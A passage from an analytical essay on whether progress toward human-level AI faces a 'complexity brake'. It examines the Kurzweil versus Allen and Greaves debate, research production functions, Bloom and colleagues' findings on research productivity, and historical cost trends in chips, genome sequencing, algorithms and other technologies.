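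In a LessWrong exchange in *mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, one participant compares DNA to the short code from which a video game generates an entire landscape. To build an organism from DNA, you also need the rules for reading it, including those for how proteins fold, and these rules may be more complex than the DNA itself. Another participant answers that such a process cannot create useful design from nothing. If you want a particular arrangement in the game Minecraft that takes 100 bits to specify, you will have to try roughly 2¹⁰⁰ starting codes to find one that produces it.

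This answer is a good defence of Kurzweil's narrower point. Natural selection acts mainly on genomes, so it cannot have shaped far more detail than genomes can hold. But Myers is right that an adult brain contains much more information than that. Some of the extra information is random, and an engineer can replace it with other random values. Some comes from experience, and Kurzweil concedes that this is a lot but points out that AI systems can learn too. The rest comes from physics and chemistry, which operate automatically in an embryo, whereas a programmer has to simulate them or find a shortcut.

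Even a very short design can be hard to understand. Rule 110, a procedure for updating a row of black and white cells, is fully defined by a table of eight yes-or-no entries. The mathematician Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation a computer can, so no general method can answer every question about what it will eventually do. A more familiar example is GPT-2, an early language model built as an artificial neural network. A few hundred lines of code and standard software libraries are enough to define and train it, but its largest version contains 1.5 billion learned numbers, and reading the code does not explain what they do.

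Kurzweil's argument therefore refutes the claim that evolution refined every circuit individually, but Allen and Greaves could drop that claim and still argue for the complexity brake. Their conclusion depends on how hard it is to discover how the brain works, and the length of its genetic instructions is a poor measure of that difficulty. The genome matters more to people who want to build something that learns as a brain does, because it is evidence that the starting design can be fairly small.

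### Copying a function without copying every part

Kurzweil also complained that Allen had misread his plan for studying the brain. He wanted scientists to learn how each type of neuron works and how groups of neurons connect, and then to apply the methods they found to AI. He did not propose to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He added that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain does similar things.

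His analogy is the pancreas. A complete model of a single insulin-producing cell would be extremely complicated, but the organ's job of regulating blood sugar is much easier to model. People with diabetes already use devices that do part of this job. A sensor measures blood sugar, a program calculates the insulin dose without simulating any cells, and a pump delivers it.

The analogy with an artificial pancreas works because doctors know what the pancreas is for. The device has to turn a few measurements into a dose, and a blood test shows whether the dose was right. The device is good evidence that engineers can ignore most biological detail once they know which function they want, but with cognition, a large part of the problem is finding out what the system computes.

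Similarly, Allen and Greaves argue that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together. They say that hundreds of attempts to link simulated neurons into a working system have all shown that doing so requires vast knowledge of what the neurons do and how their connections change.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in 2011 in *Allen & Greaves On Ems*. "Em" is his word for an emulation, a computer model that copies a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. Hanson agrees that you must understand a system to know which details you can leave out, but he argues that you don't need to know this if you can keep them all. People play recordings of songs without understanding music, because the recording contains enough detail to reproduce the sound. Hanson expects that within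 a century computers will be powerful enough that engineers could simulate a brain by brute force if nobody has understood it by then.

Unlike a recording, which only has to play the same notes again, an emulated brain has to answer questions the original was never asked. Its makers therefore need to know how the original's cells would respond to new signals as well as how they were arranged when scanned. Hanson later allowed for this, telling John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that engineers would need to understand how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the whole arrangement works at higher levels.

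That would still take a great deal of biology, which the complexity brake could slow. But the task would be limited, since there are far fewer cell types than circuits, and it would not require a theory of thought.

How much detail an emulation needs is also in dispute. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson argues that any system that processes signals has to keep them largely separate from its other physical properties, or irrelevant disturbances would ruin them. Engineers should therefore be able to ignore most of what the molecules in a brain are doing. He had earlier cited artificial ears as an example of this approach. The technology writer Timothy Lee, in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, objected that finding the important signals already requires the understanding that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary. Lee's objection is strong against an emulation that leaves out most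 of the detail, but weaker against Hanson's brute-force version, which replaces knowledge with what may be an enormous amount of computing power.

The comparison with flight can also count against Allen and Greaves. Hanson notes that engineers a century ago were much better at understanding the principles of flight than at copying birds, so they built planes. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses the same history to argue that the brain's complexity is little evidence of how hard AI is to build. Birds are also complex, but the timing of human flight depended on a few variables, above all the power and weight of engines. The equivalents for AI would be a neural network's size and training time.

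### From slow progress to a date

To rule out human-level AI by 2045, Allen and Greaves needed to show more than a slowdown. In a 2015 assessment, AI Impacts finds that their essay gives too little support for its main claims that brain science and AI research are too slow to succeed by then and are not speeding up enough. People with at least as much expertise disagree with these claims. AI Impacts adds that without comparable measures of past achievements and rates of progress, it is hard to estimate a date from the claims that progress is slow and that there is far to go.

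Allen and Greaves give no figure for the distance to human-level AI, the pace of progress or the strength of the brake, and the arrival date depends on all three. Suppose that in 2011 AI research had covered 20% of the distance and was covering another 4% each year. At a constant pace, it would need 20 more years. If the pace fell by 3% a year, it would need about 31 years and still arrive before 2045. If the pace fell by 4% a year, it would need 40 years and arrive after 2045, and at 5% a year it would never quite reach human-level AI. Nobody could have told a fall of 3% from one of 5% by looking at the history of AI.

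Myers had made a similar complaint about Kurzweil, who offered no measure of how much scientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know or how quickly they were learning. Kurzweil did at least give a date, predicting in 2006 that scientists would work out the operating principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. That time has passed, and neuroscientists are still a long way from such an account. Allen and Greaves judged better than Kurzweil how hard the brain is to understand, although AI has since advanced a great deal without that understanding.

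## How research effort and rising difficulty combine

Economists who study growth can express both Kurzweil's account and the complexity brake in one equation, the research production function. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI research in this form:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is the amount that researchers add to it each year. *R* is research effort, which economists measure in researchers or in spending adjusted for wages. The constant δ (delta) converts effort into progress. The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for duplicated work. Twice as many researchers achieve twice as much if λ is 1, but only 1.41 times as much if it is 0.5. β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances.

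Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If β is zero, A drops out, and a fixed number of researchers can keep up exponential growth forever. Kurzweil's equations describe this case, as does Paul Romer's influential 1990 model of economic growth. If β is above zero, the same number of researchers achieves smaller percentage gains as the technology advances. This is the complexity brake in mathematical form, and the economist Charles Jones built it into a growth model in 1995.

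Kurzweil's claim that advances help produce further advances and Allen and Greaves's claim that progress slows can both be true of the same data. Suppose β is 0.2 and A doubles. Thanks to better tools, the same researchers now add 1.74 times as much each year (2^0.8). They would have to add twice as much to keep the percentage growth rate steady, so the rate falls by 13%.

If research effort stays constant, β alone determines the type of curve:

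| β | Growth of A with constant effort |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Hyperbolic |
| 0 | Exponential |
| 0.2 | Fifth power of time |
| 1 | Linear |
| 2 | Square root of time |

To estimate β, economists need to express a technology's level as a number. They can do this for chips, but nobody has a comparable number for how well scientists understand the brain.

### Chips with growing and with constant effort

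For A to grow by the same percentage every year, R^λ · A^(−β) has to stay constant. R^λ grows λ times as fast as R, and A^β grows β times as fast as A. The two must cancel out, so

growth rate of A = (λ/β) · growth rate of R

A technology can therefore improve exponentially despite a brake, as long as research effort also grows exponentially. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, likewise argues that ideas get harder to find but that this alone does not imply stagnation.

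*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known example. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which is 35% a year with continuous compounding. The industry's research effort grew by about 7% a year. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula gives 7%/0.2 = 35%.

This agreement doesn't test the equation, because Bloom and colleagues obtained β by dividing 7 by 35. The data determine only the ratio of β to λ, so a β of 0.1 with a λ of 0.5 would fit equally well. But they are strong evidence against a β of zero. By 2014, the industry's research effort was 18 times its 1971 level. Without a brake and with λ = 1, the growth rate should have been 18 times as high too, and the number of transistors would have doubled every 40 days.

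Now suppose the industry had kept its effort at the 1971 level. With λ = 1, the solution of the equation is

A = (A₀^β + β · δ · R · t)^(1/β)

where A₀ is the level at the start. A β of 0.2 makes the outer exponent 5, and an initial growth rate of 35% a year gives

A/A₀ = (1 + 0.07t)⁵

The first doubling of the number of transistors on a chip takes 2.1 years, and each further doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so the tenth takes 7.4 years. After 43 years, chips would have about 1,000 times as many transistors as at the start. Doubling every two years would multiply the number by about three million over the same period.

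The slowdown would be hard to notice at first. Two years after the industry stopped increasing its effort, chips would be only about 4% behind the old trend. The growth rate would take 14 years to halve.

Research effort, like spending on AI, cannot outgrow the economy forever. If chip research could grow by only 2% a year, progress would eventually settle at 10% a year, still exponential but much slower than Moore's law.

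The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or *r*, is the number of times a technology's level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For chips, *r* is about five. Its value becomes especially important if AI starts to supply the research effort.

### The brake in other fields

Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity, the percentage improvement in a technology divided by the research effort behind it. To estimate effort, they divided research spending by the average income of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This also partly corrects for falling talent, since less able researchers should be paid less.

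They measured progress differently in each field. For crops, they used growth in yields per acre. For diseases, they estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates, and measured effort by the number of publications on clinical trials. For the economy, they used total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

| Field | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by | β (with λ = 1) |
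|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 | 6.3 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 11 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 | 6.8 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 | – |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | 14 | 4.8 | – |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 | – |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | 3.4 |

There is no β for medicine because Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in drugs approved or years of life saved, not in percentages.

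Chips have by far the weakest brake in the table. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry increased its research effort quickly, but the technology still improved by 35% a year. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while TFP grew by about 1.5% a year. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

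The figures depend on what counts as relevant research. The crop figures in the table cover only research on seeds. If work on pesticides and herbicides is included, research productivity for corn fell 12-fold instead of 52-fold, and for cotton it rose. For chips, the most conservative estimate is an eightfold fall, which implies a β of about 0.14.

The complexity brake also varies in strength over time. The productivity of cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then began to fall. The productivity of research on new drugs had fallen 11-fold by 2007 but then partly recovered.

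Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure for chips when the *American Economic Review* published their paper in 2020. The blog Nintil notes that Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States that year and also found falling research productivity.

### What counts as an idea

The most detailed criticism is Guzey, Rischel and colleagues' *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021). Bloom and colleagues assume that an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, and find that research productivity in chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose 64,197-fold over the same period.

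Both figures fit the same equation. With β = 0.2, the percentage gain per researcher is proportional to A^(−0.2), and the number of transistors each researcher adds is proportional to A^0.8. When A increases about a millionfold, the first falls roughly 16-fold and the second rises roughly 60,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. For a forecast, it hardly matters which measure we call "research productivity", because the equation predicts the same number of transistors either way.

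Bloom and colleagues admit that ideas have no natural unit and that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Guzey and colleagues make a stronger objection, which is that the paper changes units between fields. It measures medical progress in years of life because life expectancy has grown linearly, but it measures crop yields in percentages, although they have also grown linearly. Choosing the unit to match the past trend makes the output of ideas look constant, so any increase in researchers looks like a fall in their productivity. In a reply printed with the criticism, Bloom and colleagues say that linear growth only strengthens their point, since exponential growth is then even harder to achieve.

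Guzey and colleagues also show how the 18-fold fall for chips could disappear. They start from the conservative eightfold estimate, then assume that half of the remaining research was for other uses of semiconductors, that the average researcher became a quarter as productive as talent moved into software, and that ageing companies became half as efficient. Together, these assumptions would mean that ideas became twice as easy to find. The talent assumption has the largest effect and little direct evidence behind it. Guzey and colleagues themselves think it extremely unlikely that the effort needed for each doubling stayed constant.

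The choice of unit also explains why other writers have described progress as linear. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that the number of first-rate discoveries grows with the logarithm of total effort. Each first-rate discovery then takes several times as much effort as the one before, so exponentially growing effort produces discoveries at a constant rate. If effort stops growing, discoveries become steadily rarer.

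Progress in chips fits Rescher's law if each doubling of the transistor count is treated as one major discovery. Research effort grew exponentially while the industry achieved one doubling every two years, so progress was exponential when measured in transistors and linear when measured in doublings.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that the number of scientists could not keep doubling every 10 to 15 years, because there would eventually be more scientists than people. He expected the number to follow an S-curve. He also estimated that the number of outstanding scientists grows only with the square root of the total, so a field needs four times as many scientists to get twice as many outstanding ones. If only outstanding scientists moved a field forward, λ would be 0.5, and adding scientists would bring diminishing returns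 even if the problems never got harder.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that science progresses linearly although its resources grow exponentially. He doubted that physicists understood physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940. He also wrote that computers had become a million times faster since 1960, while knowledge of algorithms had grown only a few times broader. These claims are impressions, but he also offered a simulation.

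Chollet imagined a field with 100 possible discoveries, each of which had a random impact and required a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers took turns, each with 100 units of effort, and chose the remaining discoveries that gave the greatest total impact. On average, the first researcher had an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline and says that growing resources merely cancel it out, which leaves linear progress.

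His figures are closer to a square-root law than to an exponential decline. In an exponential decline, the impact would fall by the same percentage each time, but it drops by 61% and then by only 21%. If researchers always choose the discoveries with the most impact per unit of effort, total impact grows with the square root of total effort until the best discoveries run out. Under this law, the first three researchers would have impacts of 816, 338 and 259. This corresponds to a β of 2, which is a strong brake, but if effort doubled every 20 years, total impact would still double every 40 years. The simulation supports Chollet's claim that discoveries get harder, but not his claim that progress is linear.

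The same uncertainty affects forecasts of AI. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that "effective compute", which combines spending on hardware, better chips and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. AI's abilities would then grow exponentially if they are proportional to effective compute, but only linearly if each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last. Genewein and colleagues consider both outcomes possible, as well as anything in between.

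### Are ideas or markets the bottleneck?

The figure for the whole economy has a more serious problem than the choice of unit, because TFP depends on much more than research. Guzey and colleagues point out that American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In Italy, TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Italian technology did not get worse over that period, so TFP must also reflect recessions, regulation and how well an economy uses its workers and companies.

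Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, therefore study separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. They linked more than 40 years of census records on all American private companies with employees to those companies' patents. Research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, the same pattern Bloom and colleagues had found.

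But the number of patents per dollar of research rose. In the late 1970s, a company that increased its research spending by 10% typically received about 2.6% more patents. By the mid-2010s, it received about 4.8% more. To check whether companies were just patenting more trivial ideas, Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports that breakthroughs per research dollar had tripled since 1977.

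The link between patents and growth didn't weaken either. When a company's stock of patents grew ten percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster around 1980 and 3.7 points faster in the 2010s. The growth that companies had in common, whatever their patents, did decline after the early 1990s, possibly because they now benefit less from each other's ideas.

This is good evidence that companies have not become worse at producing patents, but it does not show that the brake is absent. In the research production function with λ = 1, each unit of effort produces δ · A^(1−β) new ideas. Without a brake, this number should rise in proportion to A, the stock of existing ideas. The US Patent Office issued patent number 4,000,000 in 1976 and number 10,000,000 in 2018, so the stock, measured in patents, grew 2.5-fold. According to Asterisk, the average company's patents per research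 dollar rose by only 50%, which would imply a β of about 0.6. That estimate is very rough, because the patent numbers include foreign inventions and duplicated work could also explain the gap. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that a growing number of patents each year need not mean a higher percentage growth rate.

Asterisk attributes slow economic growth to markets. The average patent now adds less to a company's stock market value, and productive companies no longer take customers from less productive ones as readily. As a result, new technology can exist for years without much effect on the economy.

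Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, reach the opposite conclusion and attribute the slowdown to falling research productivity. Growth in output per hour in American manufacturing fell from about 3.5% a year between 1987 and 2007 to almost zero between 2010 and 2022, although companies spent more on research. But like Bloom and colleagues, Lashkari and Pearce infer research productivity from economic results, so it is hard to tell from their evidence whether ideas were scarce or poorly used.

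The β of 3.4 for the whole economy is therefore probably too high as a measure of how hard it is to make discoveries. The estimate for chips is more reliable because it uses transistor counts, which do not depend on whether the best company wins the most customers.

### The burden of knowledge

A positive β does not explain why progress gets harder. One possible reason is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Tadepalli gives two examples of one-time improvements that AI developers have already made: removing duplicated text from their training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

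The economist Benjamin Jones proposed a different reason, which is closer to what Allen and Greaves had in mind. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argued that every generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything new. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves less time for research, or they can specialise and work in teams, though each person can then do less alone.

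Jones tested this with American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Each decade, inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years and the average team grew by about 17%. Inventors also became less likely to switch between technical fields. Specialisation and teamwork were greater in fields with more earlier knowledge, as his theory predicts.

Each trend has other possible explanations. For example, expensive equipment also encourages teamwork, and people may start research later because universities demand more qualifications. But one theory accounts for all three trends and the differences between fields, which makes Jones's study the best empirical support for Allen and Greaves's claim about specialised knowledge. However, the burden depends on every new scientist having to learn from the beginning, whereas developers can copy a trained AI system.

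New fields can relieve the burden for a while. Fort and colleagues found that breakthrough patents surged during the personal computer and Internet boom of the late 1980s and 1990s, then declined as those technologies matured. Breakthroughs later began to increase again.

Fort and colleagues also cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who suggest a less permanent cause of falling research productivity. As research takes up a larger share of the workforce, it draws in people who are less suited to it. The average researcher then achieves less, even if discoveries are no harder to make, but this decline stops once the share stops growing.

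Researchers also dispute whether discoveries have become less original. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They called a paper disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the older work it built on, as if it had made that work obsolete. On their scale from −1 to 1, the average score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

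Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that much of the decline comes from errors in the data. A paper with no recorded references automatically gets the highest score if anyone cites it, because the database cannot show whether later papers also cite the work it drew on. Missing references are more common for older papers. Park and colleagues maintain that the decline remains after they correct for this.

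Even if they are right, the average score is a poor measure of the pace of science. Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers published each year had stayed roughly constant. The average fell because scientists published many more papers of other kinds. This fits Rescher's law, which predicts a constant number of major discoveries a year from a rapidly growing number of scientists.

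## Historical record: chips, genome sequencing and algorithms

Chips are the best-documented case of exponential progress, although the industry needed ever more researchers to achieve it. Moore's law dates from 1965, when Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first processor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors. An AI processor that Nvidia announced in 2024 consists of two chips with 104 billion transistors each. The number of transistors per chip therefore doubled every 2.1 years on average, very close to Moore's forecast.

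But a transistor count leaves out price and speed. Nvidia's processor costs tens of thousands of dollars. Each of its chips is also about 65 times larger than Intel's, so about six of the 25 doublings came from bigger chips rather than smaller transistors. Kurzweil measured speed per dollar. He wrote that it took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second for $1,000, and that by 2001 the industry was adding another million per $1,000 every day.

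| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per dollar of famous computers | 1910–2000 | Fell from 3 years to 1 year |
| Processor speed on standard tests | 1978–2017 | 2.5 years |
| Speed of the same old program on new processors | 2000–2019 | 4.4 years |
| Computation per dollar on graphics chips | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |

The top row is Kurzweil's. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, mention two other studies that found faster-than-exponential improvement in computers over long periods. They suggest that a constant doubling time may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

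The other rows show no further acceleration. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, by Sherry and Thompson, cites a 50,000-fold improvement in hardware since 1978, which works out to one doubling every 2.5 years. For *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran one old program on two processors, from around 2000 and around 2019. The newer processor was about 20 times faster, whereas doubling every two years would have made it more than 500 times faster.

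Heat is the main reason for the gap. Until the mid-2000s, engineers could run smaller transistors at higher speeds without using more power. After that, faster chips would have overheated, so manufacturers began to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Old programs use only one core. Koch and colleagues found that a core on the newer eight-core processor slowed to half speed when the other seven were busy, so even a program that split its work perfectly among all eight would run only about 80 times faster than on the old processor.

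Graphics chips, which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once, then became the main source of cheaper computation. Epoch AI, a research group, compared 470 of them and found that computation per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. The move to graphics chips is the kind of paradigm shift Kurzweil expected, though he had predicted three-dimensional circuits. Graphics chips don't help every program equally. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading program for their type of problem that used them, because those problems involve huge tables of mostly zeros.

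### Reading the human genome

The Human Genome Project, an international programme to read all the letters of human DNA, started in 1990 and was due to finish in 15 years. Kurzweil often recalls that critics called it a failure halfway through, when scientists had read only 1% of the genome. He replies that it was on schedule, because if the amount completed doubles every year, 1% grows to 64% after six years and passes 100% in the seventh. The project's leaders declared it complete in 2003, two years early.

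His arithmetic is a good reason to reject a straight-line projection from the first 1%, which would have meant another 700 years of work. But people can't tell whether a project that is 1% finished at the halfway point is on schedule unless they also know how fast the completed share is doubling. If it had doubled every two years, the project would have finished about six years late. The planners had also reserved the early years for mapping chromosomes and improving the machines, so they never expected to have read much DNA by the halfway point.

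The genome declared complete in 2003 also left out about 8% of the letters, mostly in highly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not put in order. Scientists needed another 19 years, until 2022, to fill these gaps, compared with 13 years for the first 92%.

The cost of sequencing is a better record than the progress of one project. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked this cost since 2001 at the laboratories it funds. The table combines NHGRI's value for 2012 with figures from the same series in DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*.

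| Date | Cost of one genome | Halving time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | – |
| January 2008 | $3 million | 15 months |
| January 2012 | $8,000 | 6 months |
| May 2022 | $500 | 2.6 years |

The steep fall in sequencing costs began when laboratories replaced Sanger sequencing, which reads relatively few pieces of DNA at a time, with machines that read millions at once. After the switch, costs fell more slowly than under Moore's law. Weak competition may partly explain this, since Illumina sold most of the machines.

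Extrapolations depended heavily on their starting point. Someone who extended the 2001–2008 trend in January 2008 would have predicted a cost of about $1,200 for 2022, which is fairly close to the actual cost. Doing the same in January 2012 with the 2008–2012 trend would have given a cost of less than one cent.

NHGRI's cost figures include wages, chemicals and machines, but leave out the development of new technology and most of the analysis after sequencing. The figures since 2008 also assume that scientists can compare each new genome with an existing one, which is easier than assembling the first genome. The series measures how cheaply laboratories can read DNA, not how fast biologists learn what the DNA does.

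### Better algorithms

Calculations speed up when machines get faster, and also when a better algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, finds the same answer in fewer steps. The mathematician Martin Grötschel gave an example from linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under many constraints, such as the cheapest production schedule for a factory. He said that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Of this 43-million-fold improvement, a factor of about 1,000 came from faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 from better algorithms.

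The 82-year running time was calculated rather than measured. The figures seem to come from a test that Bixby (2015) describes in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. On the same computer, the 1988 version of a program called CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve the problem and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, which is 43,500 times faster. With the old version, a computer 1,000 times slower would have needed 29,800 days, or 82 years. Both versions used the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, so the gain came from implementing an old method more cleverly.

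The example was far from typical. Bixby (2012) reports in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* that between 1988 and 2004, better linear-programming software produced an average speedup of about 3,300-fold, while machines became about 1,600 times faster. This average gain from software is still remarkable, especially because many experts in the 1980s thought the software had little room left to improve.

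Progress later slowed. Bixby saw little further progress after 2004, and Koch and colleagues measured only a ninefold gain from better algorithms between about 2001 and 2020. The doubling time had risen from about 1.4 years to about six. Software for problems in which some of the answers must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to assign to a route, improved more, by about 50-fold over the same period.

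These averages depend heavily on how they are measured. For whole-number problems, Bixby reports a 29,530-fold gain between the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX. An earlier study that Koch and colleagues cite found a 68-fold gain between the same two versions. Time limits probably explain part of the difference. In the earlier study, the researchers stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, and the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems in that time. A problem that would have taken it a century then counts as if it had taken about eight hours. Bixby partly avoids this distortion by multiplying the gains between successive versions.

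To find out how common such gains are, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, one for each problem, such as sorting a list. They looked at how the number of steps in the worst case grows with the number of items, *n*. For a million items, an algorithm with n² steps takes a trillion steps, while one with n · log₂ n steps takes about 20 million, or 50,000 times fewer. For a thousand items, the second algorithm takes only 100 times fewer steps.

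| Number of items | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Nearly half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The typical family had only one or two improvements after its first algorithm, so these yearly rates are averages over long periods that usually had no improvement.

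Improvements also became rarer. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known, but the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the remaining improvements may be harder to find, or that researchers may have turned to approximate methods. Some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit. For example, mathematicians have proved that no method of sorting n items by comparing pairs can take far fewer than n · log₂ n steps in the worst case.

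The survey leaves out gains like Grötschel's, because a better version of the simplex algorithm doesn't change how its worst case grows with *n*. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) examined practical performance and found that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. The algorithmic gains mostly came in small steps, so progress looks much smoother when measured by practical performance than by worst-case growth.

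### Forecasts for many technologies

People remember chips, sequencing and linear programming because they improved so quickly. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, therefore collected data on 62 technologies, from beer to memory chips, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They pretended to be at a date in the past, forecast the costs that followed and compared the results with what happened. They considered six rules, of which two matter most here:

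Moore's law: c = c₀ · e^(−kt)

Wright's law: c = c₀ · (Q/Q₀)^(−w)

Here *c* is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, *t* is time and *Q* is the number of units ever produced; c₀ and Q₀ are the starting values. In this general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. In Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, it falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles.

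Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but only by a narrow margin. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found it only slightly more accurate than Moore's law. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too.

The results are so similar because production of nearly all these technologies grew exponentially. If Q = Q₀ · e^(gt), Moore's law turns into Wright's law with w = k/g. Nagy and colleagues found that this relationship held closely across their data.

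The two laws lead to very different forecasts if production stops growing. Suppose an industry has made a million units and continues to make a million a year. Cumulative production doubles after one year, then after two more and then after another four. Under Wright's law, each equal percentage fall in cost therefore takes twice as long as the one before, while under Moore's law costs keep falling at the same rate. The data can't show which is right, because annual production seldom fell much. Wright studied only how a fixed design became cheaper to manufacture, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, so his evidence didn't cover new inventions.

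Farmer and Lafond tested Moore's law on its own. They started with 66 technologies, some of which appear below.

| Technology | Years of data | Average change in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% |
| Hard disks | 20 | −44% |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% |
| Memory chips | 37 | −36% |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% |
| Crude oil | 23 | +1% |
| Nuclear electricity (US) | 20 | +14% |

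They dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including oil and nuclear electricity, and made 6,391 forecasts for the other 53, up to 20 years ahead. Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which moves by an average amount each year plus a random shock. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and looks τ (tau) years ahead, the expected squared error is

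(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

in units of the squared size of a typical yearly shock. The term τ comes from shocks that add up over time, and τ²/m from mistakes in estimating the trend. With five yearly changes, the typical error is about 1.5 shocks after one year and 14 after twenty. With 33, the error after twenty years is only about six shocks. The real squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors well.

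Nagy and colleagues forecast solar power using data up to 2009, and expected to be off by a factor of typically two for 2020 and about five for 2030. Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules started from 82 cents per watt in 2013 and implied about 27 cents in 2024. By then, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around 10 cents, so prices had fallen much faster than the central forecast but were still within its margin of error.

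These studies are good evidence that exponential improvement is common and not limited to information technology. But their selection of technologies makes such improvement look more reliable than it is, because a forecaster can't know in advance which technologies will fail to improve. The price of coal, for example, has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Farmer and Lafond also found that beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted. This fits a mild brake, though few of their records were long enough to test it.

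### Sudden jumps

Progress can also jump above its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 trends and expressed each jump as years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by two units a year and suddenly rose by 200, that would count as 100 years of progress.

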